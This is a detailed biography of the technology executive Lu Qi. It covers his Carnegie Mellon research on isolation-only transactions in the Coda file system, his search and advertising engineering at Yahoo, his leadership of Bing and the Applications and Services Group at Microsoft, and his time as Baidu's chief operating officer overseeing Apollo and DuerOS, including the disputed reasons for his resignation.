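# Lu Qi: a biography, from Fudan and Carnegie Mellon to Microsoft, Baidu and MiraclePlus

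## Education, IBM and Yahoo, 1961 to 2008

Lu Qi (陆奇, usually written Qi Lu in English) is a Chinese-American computer scientist and technology executive. He worked at Yahoo from 1998 to 2008, where his last role was head of engineering for search and advertising. He then ran large divisions at Microsoft from 2009 to 2016 and was president and chief operating officer of Baidu, the Chinese search company, in 2017 and 2018. In August 2018 he took charge of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American accelerator that takes groups of startups through a short programme and makes a small investment in each in return for equity. Since November 2019 he has led the branch's independent successor in Beijing, MiraclePlus.

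### From Shanghai to Pittsburgh

Lu was born in Shanghai in 1961. During the Cultural Revolution, his parents sent him to live with his grandfather in a Jiangsu village that had no electricity or plumbing. He hoped to study engineering and work in a shipyard, but he weighed less than the 50 kilograms that China then required of engineering students, and he was too nearsighted for physics or chemistry, Jennifer Bails writes in *Bing It On* (2010), a profile for Carnegie Mellon University's magazine. He could still study mathematics, which might lead to a job teaching middle school, or computer science, which might lead to a job in a radio factory. His parents thought the factory job was the better prospect.

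Lu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1984 and a master's in 1987, and stayed on to teach there for about $10 a month. He taught six days a week and usually spent the seventh cycling across the city to see his parents. One Sunday it rained too hard for the ride, and somebody knocked at his dormitory door to ask him to help fill the seats at a guest lecture. In Bails's account the visitor was a professor, but in another version it was a student. The lecturer was Edmund Clarke of Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, a pioneer of model checking, a method for finding bugs in hardware and software. Clarke later shared the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

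Lu interrupted the talk with questions and continued the discussion afterwards, mentioning conference papers he had published in a related field. Clarke asked whether he would like to do a doctorate in the United States. Lu could not afford it, but some months later Carnegie Mellon wrote to offer him a stipend and waived the $45 application fee. He arrived in 1988 with little more than $50, the second Chinese student the School of Computer Science had admitted.

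### Isolation-only transactions

Lu worked in a different field from Clarke's, distributed file systems, which let many people share one set of files over a network. His adviser was Mahadev Satyanarayanan, whose group had built an experimental distributed file system called Coda. The Mathematics Genealogy Project dates Lu's thesis, *Improving Data Consistency for Mobile File Access Using Isolation-Only Transactions*, to 1996. It addresses the inconsistencies that can arise when people edit shared files offline.

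*Mobile Information Access* (Satyanarayanan, 1996) describes how Coda let a laptop keep working after it lost its network connection. While the laptop was online, a program called Venus cached the files its user was likely to need, based on what the user had opened recently and a list the user could edit. When the connection dropped, applications kept reading and writing the cached copies, and Venus logged each change. It sent the changes to the servers when the connection returned. The group first demonstrated this in October 1990, and its members used a fuller version from early 1991. In 1993, Lu and five co-authors published a paper on what the group had learned from using it.

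Coda let two people change the same file at once and checked for conflicts afterwards. If a laptop and an office machine had both changed the same report, Coda detected the conflict when the laptop reconnected. But neither Coda nor any other Unix system could detect a conflict between a file that someone read and a file that the same person then wrote. Satyanarayanan's example is a chief executive who copies a budget spreadsheet to a laptop, goes offline and writes a report from its figures. Meanwhile, someone updates the spreadsheet on the server. Because nobody else has changed the report, Coda copies it back to the server with the wrong figures and gives no warning.

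The remedy was to group file operations into transactions. In databases a transaction is a set of operations that the system handles as a unit, normally with four guarantees:

- atomicity: either all of the operations take effect or none do;
- consistency: the data still obey the database's rules afterwards;
- isolation: transactions running at the same time do not corrupt each other's results;
- durability: a finished result survives a crash.

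Lu's transactions guaranteed little beyond isolation, hence the name. A crash halfway through a job could leave half its output behind, and work done offline became permanent only if it passed a check on reconnection. In return, the mechanism was light enough for the laptops of the early 1990s and worked with existing programs. A user could start an ordinary Unix command from a special shell, which ran the whole command as a transaction without modifying it.

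In *Improving data consistency in mobile computing using isolation-only transactions*, Lu and Satyanarayanan (1995) based the check on serializability. A set of transactions is serializable if running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same combined result.

Suppose a programmer caches a program's source code and version 3 of `libutil.a`, a library of shared routines. She goes offline and runs `make`, a Unix tool that reads the source code and the library and writes a new copy of the program. Meanwhile, a colleague in the office installs version 4 of the library on the server. They have written different files, so a check for files that both people had changed would find no conflict. Without transactions, the server would end up with version 4 of the library and a program built from version 3. The same problem would arise if the colleague had edited a header file,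 which contains shared declarations that source code pulls in when it is compiled.

Serializability alone does not rule this out. Building the program and then updating the library is a valid one-at-a-time order, and it produces exactly the files in question. To reject the build, the system must require that the offline work still be right if it comes after everything the servers have accepted in the meantime. Here, that means checking whether any file the build read has since changed. The library has gone from version 3 to version 4, so the system rejects the build.

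Venus can then resolve the conflict in several ways. The obvious one for a build is to run it again, and in Satyanarayanan's demonstration Venus automatically repeated the `make` with the new library. The same session included a typesetting job that had no such conflict, so Venus accepted its results unchanged. Rerunning works for a compiler, which needs no human judgement, but not for the chief executive's report, because no program can rewrite it from the new figures. For some kinds of file, such as calendars or electronic chequebooks, Coda can call a small program written for the format that distinguishes real contradictions from compatible changes. If no automatic method works, the user repairs the files by hand.

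*Resource conservation in a mobile transaction system* (Lu and Satyanarayanan, 1997) measured how much processor time, disk traffic, disk space and crash-resistant memory, where Venus keeps its records, the mechanism used on a laptop. The demands were all modest, and Lu and Satyanarayanan concluded that even a very limited machine could run it. There was less evidence of how much stale work it would save people from. In January 1996 Satyanarayanan described the transaction prototype as complete but still awaiting more extensive use, and Coda as a whole had about 25 regular users, all of them its own developers or other computer scientists.

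### IBM and Yahoo's search engine

Lu was a research staff member at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, from 1996 to 1998. According to Bails, he insisted on working on Internet projects there. Ye-Yi Wang, who came to Carnegie Mellon as a visiting scholar in the same year as Lu, remembered him predicting that the Internet would become part of everyone's daily life and wanting to help make that happen.

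In 1998 he joined Yahoo as a rank-and-file engineer. For much of the next decade, Yahoo had no general web search engine of its own. It had grown up around a directory of websites that its staff compiled by hand, and it bought search results from other companies, from 2000 mainly from Google. Peter Burrows therefore simplifies when he writes in Businessweek's *Is Qi Lu Microsoft's Search Engine Savior?* (2009) that Lu led the development of Yahoo's search technology "for a decade".

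That arrangement grew awkward as Google became a competitor. In 2003 Yahoo bought the search company Inktomi, and then Overture, an advertising company that owned two more engines, AltaVista and AlltheWeb. A search engine needs a crawler to collect pages, an index recording which words occur on which pages, and a method for ordering the results. Yahoo now owned several of each, and Lu came to oversee combining the three acquired engines into one, which Yahoo launched in 2004.

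Yahoo promoted Lu in 2006, and its chief technology officer, Farzad Nazem, credited him with assembling a world-class team of search engineers. When he left the company, he was executive vice president of engineering for search and advertising technology, with about 3,000 engineers under him. Microsoft (2008) reported in its announcement of his hiring that he had 20 US patents.

### Search advertising and Project Panama

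Yahoo needed more than a good search engine, because the money came from the advertisements beside the results. Selling those places, usually by auction, is called search advertising. An advertiser picks a phrase, such as "running shoes", and states the most it will pay each time somebody clicks on its ad. Every search for the phrase sets off an automatic auction among the advertisers bidding on it. The search company earns money only when somebody clicks, so its income depends on how often people click as well as on the price of a click.

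Take a page with room for one ad, and three bidders:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Searchers who click | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0 cents |
| B | $1.00 | 4% | 4.0 cents |
| C | $0.50 | 5% | 2.5 cents |

In these auctions the winner typically pays the lowest price that would still have won. If the highest bid wins, A gets the place and pays B's bid of $1.00 a click, so a thousand searches bring ten clicks and $10. If the company instead ranks ads by the last column, which is the most it can expect to earn each time it shows the ad, B wins. B must pay 62.5 cents a click to match C's 2.5 cents per search (2.5 cents divided by 4%), so a thousand searches bring 40 clicks and $25. The company earns two and a half times as much by passing over the highest bidder, and more people see an ad they want to click on.

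In the mid-2000s, Yahoo's advertising system, which came from Overture, put the highest bidder first, while Google's also took account of click rates. Project Panama, the rebuilding of Yahoo's system, was meant to close the gap with Google, and Yahoo switched its American ads to the new ranking in February 2007.

Lu oversaw the engineering of Panama. Dave Karnstedt, a former senior Yahoo executive who worked on it with him, told Bails that it took two years, with many millions of dollars at stake, and called it "an unbelievably complicated engineering effort". Google had ranked ads by expected income before Yahoo did, so the achievement was replacing a large business's advertising system while advertisers kept using it.

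### Reputation and departure

People who worked with Lu at Yahoo speak of him with something close to awe, mostly because of how hard he worked. He slept a few hours a night. Karnstedt thought Lu got his authority from effort and had no need to pull rank. Tim Cadogan, another Yahoo colleague, told Bails that Yahoo's search technology came very close to Google's and that people at Google "were actually pretty worried" about it. These colleagues were friendly to Lu and were speaking to the magazine of his old university, and Cadogan was describing the mood at a company he did not work for. But people at Google made similar remarks. Udi Manber of Google called Lu probably his best competition. Arup Mukherjee, who had worked for Lu before moving to Google, thought that Yahoo's search under him "got much further than most people expected".

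*Microsoft's Google Envy, Part 396* (2008), a commentary published in December after Microsoft had hired him, was less enthusiastic. It credited him with helping to build a very credible search engine, but pointed out that he had never run a business or managed a product, and questioned whether an engineer was what Microsoft's online services needed. This was a fair assessment of his years at Yahoo, where his responsibility was technology and the technology was good.

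Yahoo did not win the search market. By 2010 it handled about 18 percent of searches, while Google handled 63 percent. Bails cites analysts who say Yahoo did not invest enough to keep pace. Burrows points to another advantage for Google, which by 2009 handled almost two-thirds of all queries and so could learn more than anyone else from how people reacted to its results. If that is right, an engine nearly as good as Google's was always likely to fall behind, however well Lu's engineers did their jobs.

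Lu left Yahoo in August 2008, after ten years. The company was falling further behind in search, and Microsoft had tried to buy it earlier that year. He seems to have planned his exit for some time, but not what he would do next. He considered starting a company, going into venture capital, or moving back to Shanghai, where his parents still lived, though he didn't return to work in China until 2017. In the meantime, Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for his advice on search, flew to San Jose to hear it, and came away wanting to hire him.

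## Microsoft: Bing, Office and early AI strategy, 2009 to 2016

From January 2009 to 2013, Lu was president of Microsoft's Online Services Division (at first called the Online Services Group), which included the company's search engine, the MSN website and online advertising. The division lost money every year he ran it. From 2013 until he left in the autumn of 2016, he was executive vice president of the Applications and Services Group, where he still oversaw the search engine and also took on Office and Skype.

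### Recruitment

Ballmer met Lu in San Jose in September 2008 and they talked for almost half a day. In Microsoft's *New President of Online Services Group Sees Chance to Make Impact* (2008), Lu recalled being won over by Ballmer's promises to keep funding research and development in search and to protect the quality of the product. According to Burrows, Ballmer was also willing to wait years for the investment to pay off. Lu told Burrows that "the more I thought about it, the more it seemed like a duty", because he saw a real chance of making search more competitive.

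Microsoft announced Lu's appointment on 4 December 2008, and he started on 5 January. Mintz (2008) reported for the Associated Press that the post had been empty since July, when Kevin Johnson, a driving force behind the failed bid for Yahoo, left the company. Sandeep Aggarwal, an analyst at Collins Stewart, thought a search agreement with Yahoo was now very likely. He told Internet News, in *Microsoft Snags Ex-Yahoo Exec in Search Revamp*, that people who knew Yahoo's technology would help Microsoft prepare for one.

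Microsoft put Lu in charge of search, advertising technology and its online information services (Microsoft, 2008). Satya Nadella, who later became chief executive, ran the group's research and development and reported to Lu. On the day it announced Lu's appointment, Microsoft moved the group's field sales staff into a central sales organisation under its chief operating officer, Kevin Turner, so Lu did not run advertising sales.

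Microsoft had started building its own search technology only in 2003. When Lu arrived, its search engine, Live Search, was losing market share, and by May 2009 it handled 8 percent of American searches, compared with Google's 64 percent.

### The launch of Bing

Ballmer unveiled the replacement, Bing, on 28 May 2009, and the public could try it from 1 June. Microsoft backed it with a marketing campaign of about $100 million. *Power Point* (Shambora, 2009) reported that Ballmer called it "a big first step" and said many more had to follow.

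Microsoft's researchers had found that people said they were happy with search engines but failed to find what they wanted almost half the time. A quarter of clicks on search pages took the user back to the previous page, which suggested a wasted visit. Bing therefore displayed a short summary of a page when the user pointed at its link. Microsoft also designed Bing to help with longer decisions, such as choosing a car or planning a holiday. In an example from Bails, Bing answered a search for flights from Pittsburgh to Seattle with a chart of how the fare was likely to change, while Google listed links to travel sites.

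Bing launched less than five months after Lu's first day, with Nadella's engineers already in place, so CompassList, a research firm that covers startups, gives him too much credit for the launch when it calls him "the father of Bing". Lu's work on Bing was mostly running it for the next four years. Danny Sullivan, editor of the trade blog Search Engine Land, saw the new engine before its release and told Burrows that it had nice changes but "no game changers". He doubted that Microsoft realised how far behind Google it was.

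### Why Microsoft wanted Yahoo's searches

Much of that gap came from scale, because Google had more users whose clicks it could learn from. If most people skip the first result and click on the third, or click on the first and come straight back, the order is probably wrong. Even a small engine sees plenty of clicks for common queries, but not for rare ones.

Suppose Americans type a query 800 times a month, and each search engine tests two orderings of the results, each on half its users. Google, with 64 percent of searches, shows each ordering 256 times a month. If each ordering satisfies about half the people who see it, the two success rates will typically differ by about 4 percentage points through luck alone. Microsoft, with 8 percent, shows each ordering 32 times, and the typical difference from luck is about 12 points. If one ordering is really 10 points better, Google has a fair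 chance of noticing within a month, while Microsoft needs eight months to collect the same evidence.

Scale also affects the price of advertisements, because a small engine attracts fewer bidders. In the three-advertiser auction above, B paid 62.5 cents a click to beat C. If C doesn't advertise on the smaller engine, B only has to outrank A, which costs 50 cents a click, and a thousand searches earn $20 instead of $25. In *Why Microsoft and Yahoo had to do a deal* (Sellers, 2009), Ballmer said he wanted every keyword that advertisers bought on Google to be on Microsoft's system too. He also regretted not entering search earlier.

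The quickest way to get more queries and bidders was to take over Yahoo's. On 29 July 2009 the two companies announced an agreement, with these main terms in the release from Microsoft (2009):

- For ten years, Bing would supply the search results on Yahoo's sites, and Microsoft's advertising system, adCenter, would run the auctions.
- Yahoo would receive 88 percent of the search revenue from its own sites for the first five years.
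- Microsoft would guarantee Yahoo's revenue per search in each country for the first 18 months after the switch there.
- Yahoo's sales staff would handle the premium search advertisers of both companies.
- Microsoft would get an exclusive ten-year licence to Yahoo's core search technology.

Microsoft paid nothing up front. Yahoo expected its operating income to rise by about $500 million a year, partly because it could stop paying for its own search engine. Bing would replace the engine Lu's teams had built at Yahoo, though he could now use their technology at Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft's Lu A Formidable Search Foe For Google*, summarising a New York Times profile, describes him as "apparently instrumental" in helping to bring about the agreement. Ballmer had wanted Yahoo's search business since before he hired Lu, so the idea can't have originated with Lu.

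### Market share and losses

Under the terms, Microsoft kept 12 cents of each dollar earned from searches on Yahoo's own sites, and it had to run the service. The deal made sense only if the extra data and bidders raised the value of every search. But revenue per search initially fell in the year to June 2011 because adCenter performed poorly with the new mix of traffic, according to Microsoft's *Discussion & Analysis*. The division's cost of revenue rose by $641 million that year, which Microsoft attributed to the Yahoo agreement and to higher payments to other companies for sending it searches.

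The table gives the division's results for Microsoft's fiscal years, which end in June. The later figures come from Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* and *Online Services Division Performance*. Bing's share in 2010 comes from Bails.

| Year to June | Revenue | Operating loss | Bing's US share | Share including Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
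| 2009 | $2.1 billion | $1.6 billion | 8% before launch | – |
| 2010 | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion | about 13% | – |
| 2011 | $2.5 billion | $2.6 billion | about 14% | about 27% |
| 2012 | $2.9 billion | $8.1 billion | about 16% | about 26% |
| 2013 | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 17.9% | – |

Microsoft first reported the division's 2009 loss as $2.4 billion, according to its *Financial Review*, but lowered the figure to $1.6 billion in later accounts that defined the division more narrowly. Lu was at Microsoft for only the second half of that year.

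The 2012 loss includes a $6.2 billion write-down, mainly on aQuantive, an online advertising company that Microsoft had bought in 2007 for about $6 billion. A write-down records that a business is worth less than its owner paid, and it takes no cash out of the company. Without it, the loss would have been about $1.9 billion. Lu had no part in the purchase, but after three and a half years under him the division's prospects did not justify the price.

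### How far Bing succeeded

Bing's share of American searches more than doubled while Lu ran the division. It kept rising after he moved to his second job, still overseeing Bing, and reached 20.3 percent in mid-2015. The division's revenue grew by half between 2009 and 2013. Its loss in 2013 was half that of 2011. About half of the improvement in 2013 came from higher revenue, mostly because Microsoft earned more from each search. Most of the rest came from lower payments for traffic and less marketing.

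In 2014 Nadella forecast that Bing would make a profit in fiscal 2016, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Expects Bing To Be Profitable, On A Standalone Basis, In FY16*. Bing did make a profit that year, and in its annual report Microsoft (2016) gave much of the credit to Windows 10, then running on more than 400 million devices. The profit was for Bing alone, so it can't be compared directly with the old division's losses, which also covered MSN and other advertising.

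Bing's quality is harder to judge. The first reviews were mostly positive, and by 2013 it was supplying Yahoo's ordinary search results worldwide, which a technically poor engine could hardly have done. Microsoft had also built Bing into Windows, Office, Xbox and Windows Phone, so some of its value may not have appeared in the division's revenue.

Bing's division lost about $14 billion over the four full fiscal years that Lu ran it, or about $8 billion without the write-down. Its losses exceeded its revenue in both 2010 and 2011, and CBS News called it a "sinkhole".

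Google did not lose ground either. It had 64 percent of American searches when Bing was launched, and CompassList puts it at 63.9 percent at the end of 2015, against Bing's 20.9 percent. Bing must therefore have taken its new users from Yahoo and smaller engines. Between June 2011 and June 2012, Bing's own share rose by 1.2 percentage points while the combined share of Bing and Yahoo fell by one point. Microsoft was already answering Yahoo's searches, so a user who moved from Yahoo to Bing gave it no additional data to learn from. Microsoft still gained financially from the move, because it no longer had to give Yahoo 88 percent of the revenue from that user's searches.

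Before he started, Lu had said of Google that "we're here to win". Later, at a Microsoft event in Israel, he told Globes, in *Search could be a whole lot better*, that he saw Bing as a mission and not as a battle against Google. Judged as a mission, Bing did well, since it survived as a large independent engine and eventually covered its costs. But Ballmer hired Lu to compete with Google, and after seven years and billions of dollars Google's share was the same as at the start, which bore out Sullivan's view of the size of the gap.

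### The Applications and Services Group

In July 2013 Microsoft reorganised itself by function, and Lu took over the Applications and Services Group. By the time he left, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has lost one of his key lieutenants*, he was responsible for research and development for Office, Office 365, SharePoint, Exchange, Yammer, Lync, Skype, Bing and MSN, along with the advertising business. This was a much larger job than his previous one, since the division that sold Office had brought in $24.7 billion and made an operating profit of $16.2 billion in the year before the reorganisation.

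Nadella had left Lu's division in 2011 to run Microsoft's server business. In February 2014 he succeeded Ballmer as chief executive, and Lu now reported to his former subordinate. Business Insider says Terry Myerson won a power struggle with Lu over Bing and MSN early in Nadella's tenure, but this is difficult to reconcile with its own list of Lu's responsibilities when he left, which includes both Bing and MSN. Lu kept his position in the reorganisation of June 2015, when three other senior executives lost theirs. Microsoft (2015) defined his group's task as "reinventing productivity services" across all devices.

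Much of this meant turning Office from desktop programs into subscription services and apps that also ran on iPhones and Android phones. Diya TV, an American broadcaster for South Asian audiences, credits Lu with leading the change. By 2016 more than 70 million people a month were using the business version of Office 365. But Microsoft began investing in Office 365 before Lu took over, and Rajesh Jha ran it day to day, so Lu's share of its success is uncertain.

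### AI and bots

Nadella's plans for AI relied heavily on Lu's group. In 2014 Nadella said that from then on, spending on Bing would support products such as Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, and Delve, which found relevant documents for Office users. Search engineers were already working on a problem that assistants also face, which is guessing what someone means from a few words.

In the spring of 2016 Nadella declared that Microsoft would play a key role in the market for conversational bots, programs that people instruct in ordinary language. A week earlier, the company had withdrawn Tay, its first American chatbot, after less than a day because users had badly manipulated it (Fortune, 2016).

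Bloomberg's *Microsoft creates new AI research group as Qi Lu leaves* calls Lu "a key architect" of Nadella's strategy for AI and bots. This is plausible because Lu was responsible for the search technology behind the assistants, and for Skype and Office, where people might use them. But his position does not establish which ideas were his. In his farewell message, Nadella warmly praised Lu for laying foundations for later work across the company, but named no AI product or decision as Lu's. It is safest to say that Lu ran many of the teams that had to carry out the strategy and probably helped to shape it.

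### Departure in 2016

Nadella announced Lu's departure in an email to staff on 29 September 2016, which MSPoweruser reprinted in *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016). He wrote that Lu had made "a difficult and very personal decision" to leave so that he could concentrate on recovering from health conditions caused by an earlier injury. The email did not describe the injury, but the technology site Recode, which broke the story, attributed it to a bicycle accident several months before, according to CRN's *Microsoft Applications And Services Exec Qi Lu Steps Down For Reported Recuperation*. Once he had recovered, Lu was to advise Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder.

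The same email divided up his group. Jha took charge of Office and, over the following weeks, Skype. The engineers working on Bing and Cortana joined Microsoft's research organisation in a new AI and Research Group of more than 5,000 people, led by Harry Shum, a computer vision researcher who had worked on Bing.

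## Baidu: president and chief operating officer, 2017 to 2018

Baidu appointed Lu group president and chief operating officer on 16 January 2017. It was his first job in China since he left Fudan for Pittsburgh in 1988, and he held it until July 2018.

### Why Baidu wanted him

Lu had spent years at Yahoo and Microsoft competing with a dominant search engine, and at Baidu he worked for one. Google had closed its Chinese search site in 2010, and in August 2017 Baidu handled 76 percent of searches in China, according to Axios' *Chinese search giant Baidu is searching for its next act* (2017). But advertisers were moving elsewhere. In 2016 they spent more in China on e-commerce sites than on search engines, Li Yuan wrote in a Wall Street Journal column carried by Fox Business. Baidu had once been China's largest internet company. By March 2017 it was worth about $60 billion, while Alibaba and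 Tencent were each worth more than $250 billion, according to Caixin Global's *In Search of Revenue, Baidu Overhauls Its Business Engine* (2017).

Baidu had also damaged its own reputation. In 2016 a 21-year-old student died after an experimental cancer treatment he had found through its search engine, and regulators tightened the rules on medical advertising. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *Baidu's Sales Drop Amid Scrutiny Into Health Ads* (2017) estimated that healthcare brought in 20 to 30 percent of search revenue, or roughly a fifth of Baidu's total sales. Revenue fell in the last two quarters of 2016.

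Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, wanted the company to focus mainly on AI for the next decade. In the announcement from Baidu (2017), he said this required the best global talent and called Lu a leading authority on AI. Calling him that was generous, since Lu's own research had been on file systems, but he had run large engineering organisations that used AI. The two men had known each other since 1997. Lu told Li Yuan that he had turned down bigger and stronger companies because they would have needed only 70 percent of his abilities.

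The announcement put Lu in charge of products, technology, sales, marketing and operations. At Microsoft he had never controlled advertising sales. All business unit heads were to report to him, according to The Jakarta Post's *Microsoft veteran will help run Chinese search giant Baidu* (2017). But his authority depended on Li's support. Li and his wife, Melissa Ma, who had returned to the company a few weeks before Lu's appointment, together held 31 percent of the voting rights.

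### Closures and disposals

Baidu had spent heavily on services that people order online and use offline, such as takeaway meals, group discounts and doctors' appointments, but most were struggling to make money. On 9 February 2017, less than four weeks after Lu's appointment, news broke that Baidu was closing its mobile health division. A former executive of the division told Caixin Global (2017) that it had never built up enough market influence or medical resources. Baidu moved part of the medical team into its AI and search teams.

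In August 2017 Baidu sold its food delivery business, Waimai, to Ele.me, a rival backed by Alibaba. People close to the deal told Caixin Global (2017) that it involved $800 million. *Ele.me Paid USD636 Million for Baidu Waimai, Financials Show* (Liao, 2017) gives a lower figure, but this is the investment income Baidu recorded from the sale, which may not equal the price. Lu also handled the stock market listing of iQiyi, Baidu's loss-making video service, in early 2018.

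Caixin Global's *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside* (2018) credits Lu with taking charge of these spin-offs and disposals. He probably didn't originate them all. The decision to close the health division came so soon after he arrived that it must already have been in preparation, and Li himself said in early 2017 that Baidu would drop uncompetitive businesses. The company changed its mind about food delivery during Lu's first months, though. Abkowitz and Steinberg (2017) recalled in *Baidu Is Selling Takeout Delivery Business to Alibaba-Backed Ele.me* that in the spring Baidu's chief financial officer was still describing a "visible path to sustainability and profitability" for the business.

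### Three AI groups

Baidu spent more on AI while it cut back elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2017 it spent 2.8 billion yuan ($412 million) on research and development, 35 percent more than a year earlier. Over the next year Baidu organised its AI work into three groups, and Lu ran two of them himself.

| Group | Formed | Work | General manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Group | March 2017 | Underlying technology, such as speech, vision and language | Wang Haifeng |
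| Intelligent Driving Group | March 2017 | Driverless and connected cars, including Apollo | Lu |
| Smart Living Group | March 2018 | The DuerOS voice assistant and household devices | Lu |

The driving group combined three units. One worked on "level 4" cars, which need no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. Another worked on "level 3" cars, which drive themselves but may need a person to take over, and the third connected phones to cars. 42how's *Lu Qi's departure* (2018) reports that different executives had previously led the level 3 and level 4 units. Lu put them under one manager but kept them as separate teams.

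Baidu's AI strategy predated Lu's appointment. The company had tested a driverless car on Beijing's roads in December 2015, and Andrew Ng, its chief scientist, called himself "the principal architect of Baidu's AI strategy" when he resigned in March 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported. Lu then concentrated the company's money and management on that strategy and turned the research into products.

### Apollo

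In April 2017 Lu announced that Baidu would open its self-driving technology to other companies, under the name Apollo. NetEase's *Baidu Announces Project Apollo And Opens Up Its Autonomous Driving Platform* lists the main parts of the software:

- obstacle perception, which finds other vehicles and people in the data from the car's sensors;
- trajectory planning, which chooses a path around them;
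- vehicle control, which turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking;
- an operating system on which the other parts run.

Developers would also get tools, recommended sensors and other hardware, and online services for mapping and for testing software in simulated traffic. A carmaker could build a self-driving system from these parts instead of starting from nothing.

Baidu released the software in stages. The first version, in July 2017, could record a person driving a car and then repeat the manoeuvres, according to Robohub's *Baidu's self-driving tech plans revealed* (2017). That might be enough for a fixed route on a closed site, but not for avoiding a pedestrian who was not there during the recording. In September, Baidu added detailed maps and, two months ahead of plan, obstacle perception. It also set up a 10 billion yuan ($1.52 billion) fund to invest in 100 self-driving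 projects over three years, Fortune (2017) reported.

Baidu gave the software away for much the same reason that Google gives Android to phone makers. It did not make cars, but it could earn money from the maps and other services used in cars that ran its software. Lu counted more than 250 carmakers in China and thought none had strong technology of its own, so many of them might accept a free system. Baidu also hoped to get driving data from its partners' cars. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in every 100,000 kilometres of driving. A hundred test cars, each covering 200 kilometres a day, would meet it once in five days, while 10,000 partner cars would meet it 20 times a day. Baidu would gain this advantage only if partners sent their data back, so Lu emphasized data-sharing. He also expected openness to attract engineers, whom Baidu needed. Four leading figures in its self-driving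 work had left by then, according to NetEase's article.

"If Apollo performs well, we will catch up with and even surpass Google," Lu told Li Yuan. Apollo had more than 50 partners at its launch, including Ford, Bosch and Nvidia, and BMW Group put the number at 118 when it announced its agreement with Baidu. Interest was wide, but companies could join without committing to use Apollo in the cars they sold, so the number of partners was a poor guide to how many cars would use the software. Baidu set an ambitious timetable, promising full autonomy on motorways and city streets by 2020, and Lu expected mass production of fully autonomous vehicles by early 2021.

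### DuerOS

DuerOS is software that lets people control speakers, televisions, refrigerators and other devices by voice. As with Apollo, Baidu supplied the system and relied largely on other manufacturers to build it into products. In February 2017 Baidu bought Raven Tech, a startup that made a voice assistant and smart home equipment. Lew (2017) calls this the first acquisition guided by Lu. The startup's founder reported directly to him, and its team produced Raven H, a speaker that Baidu launched that November to demonstrate what DuerOS could do. Jing Kun ran the DuerOS business day to day.

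By January 2018, people had activated more than 50 million devices with DuerOS, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu Consolidates Smart Living Units in AI Push*. Only a little over 10 million were active in a given month, which better indicates how many people found the assistant useful.

Lu thought DuerOS had a chance abroad because of the kind of homes people live in. A smart speaker has to pick out a voice from several metres away, and the acoustics depend on the room. In a Y Combinator podcast interview (2017), he argued that American products suited spacious American homes, while Chinese homes were closer to those in Japan, India or Brazil.

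### Lu on AI as a business

In the same interview, published in November 2017, Lu gave his fullest account of why he expected China to do well in AI. He said that even a million excellent engineers could not write a program that understood conversation, because such a system has to learn from data. He therefore expected data to become a "primary means of production", as land had been in the agricultural era. Chinese policy made data much easier to acquire and use in certain areas, which he thought gave the country a structural advantage.

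Lu's own example, driverless cars, relied at least as much on government help as on data. He said five city governments were working with Apollo, and described plans for street infrastructure that would help a car's sensors as street lights help human eyes. He predicted that within three to five years China would have more driverless cars, in more varied uses, than any other country. He was less optimistic about basic research. He said China was unlikely to produce work like that of DeepMind and OpenAI in the next few years, though he hoped to see Chinese equivalents in five to ten.

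Lu said that Baidu, like Microsoft, was strong in algorithms but weak in understanding what users needed, and that old habits made this hard to change. During his time at Microsoft, he had broken his hip while learning to ride a bicycle with reversed steering, an exercise meant to teach him how hard it is to unlearn a habit.

At Baidu, Lu held regular meetings, usually 90 minutes long, where employees could question senior managers. One employee asked him why all of the company's products were mediocre, according to the second part of KrASIA's *Baidu lost its top AI expert LU Qi*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese technology site 36Kr. Employees told 36Kr that such openness was new at Baidu.

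### Resignation

On 18 May 2018 Baidu (2018) announced that Lu would step down as chief operating officer in July and remain vice chairman of the board. Lu said in a statement that for "personal and family reasons" he could no longer work full-time in China. He planned to spend more time with his family in the United States and to work in research and investment.

One unnamed person close to the matter gave 36Kr a different explanation. According to this person, Lu had proposed removing auctioned search ads in some sectors to protect Baidu's reputation. This would have cost only a small part of the profit, but four senior managers in the search business refused, and the conflict led him to resign. KrASIA published this account in English. Caixin Global summarised other Chinese media reports, in which insiders said he might have met resistance to his reorganisation and his open style.

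Lu denied that he had resigned over a dispute. Caixin Global's *Baidu Executive Denies His Departure Due to Management Issues* (2018) reports that, on the Monday after the announcement, he told staff that his reasons were "purely personal" and that he had worked well with the other executives. His next job, at Y Combinator, was also in China, but it let him travel between China and the United States, so it does not contradict his explanation. A dispute over advertising is plausible because Baidu depended on advertising, and Lu could have had both reasons for leaving. But one anonymous source is not enough to establish that the dispute caused his resignation.

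Lu remained on the board for another year. On 2 July 2019, Baidu announced that the investor Jixun Foo would replace him as a director (Lee, 2019, *百度委任符绩勋出任公司董事 陆奇将离任*; Fang, 2019, *Baidu Gets New Director to Replace Former COO Lu Qi*). SAP, the German software company on whose supervisory board Lu sits, dates his Baidu roles from 2017 to 2019 in its biography *Dr. Qi Lu* because it lists his board and executive positions together, although the executive ones ended in 2018.

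### The share price

According to CompassList, Baidu's shares rose nearly 60 percent during Lu's time there, then fell 15 percent in two trading days after the news, a loss of $14.7 billion. A Reuters column in The Hindu (2018) gives a similar rise, 58 percent up to the day before the announcement, but the fall was closer to 14 percent. The shares dropped about 9.5 percent on the Friday, to $253.01, which implies a starting price of about $280, and closed at $240.51 on the Monday. The fall cost shareholders roughly $14 billion, but the shares were still about 36 percent above their level when Lu arrived.

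The fall shows that investors had expected Lu to stay and thought it mattered. But we can't tell how much of it reflected his own value and how much reflected what they read into his exit, such as a possible quarrel or a return to costly distractions at Baidu. The longer rise is even harder to attribute to one person, because Baidu started from a low point after the advertising scandal, and Alibaba and Tencent grew faster. In March 2017 Baidu was worth nearly a quarter as much as either of them, and after the Friday fall it was worth less than a fifth.

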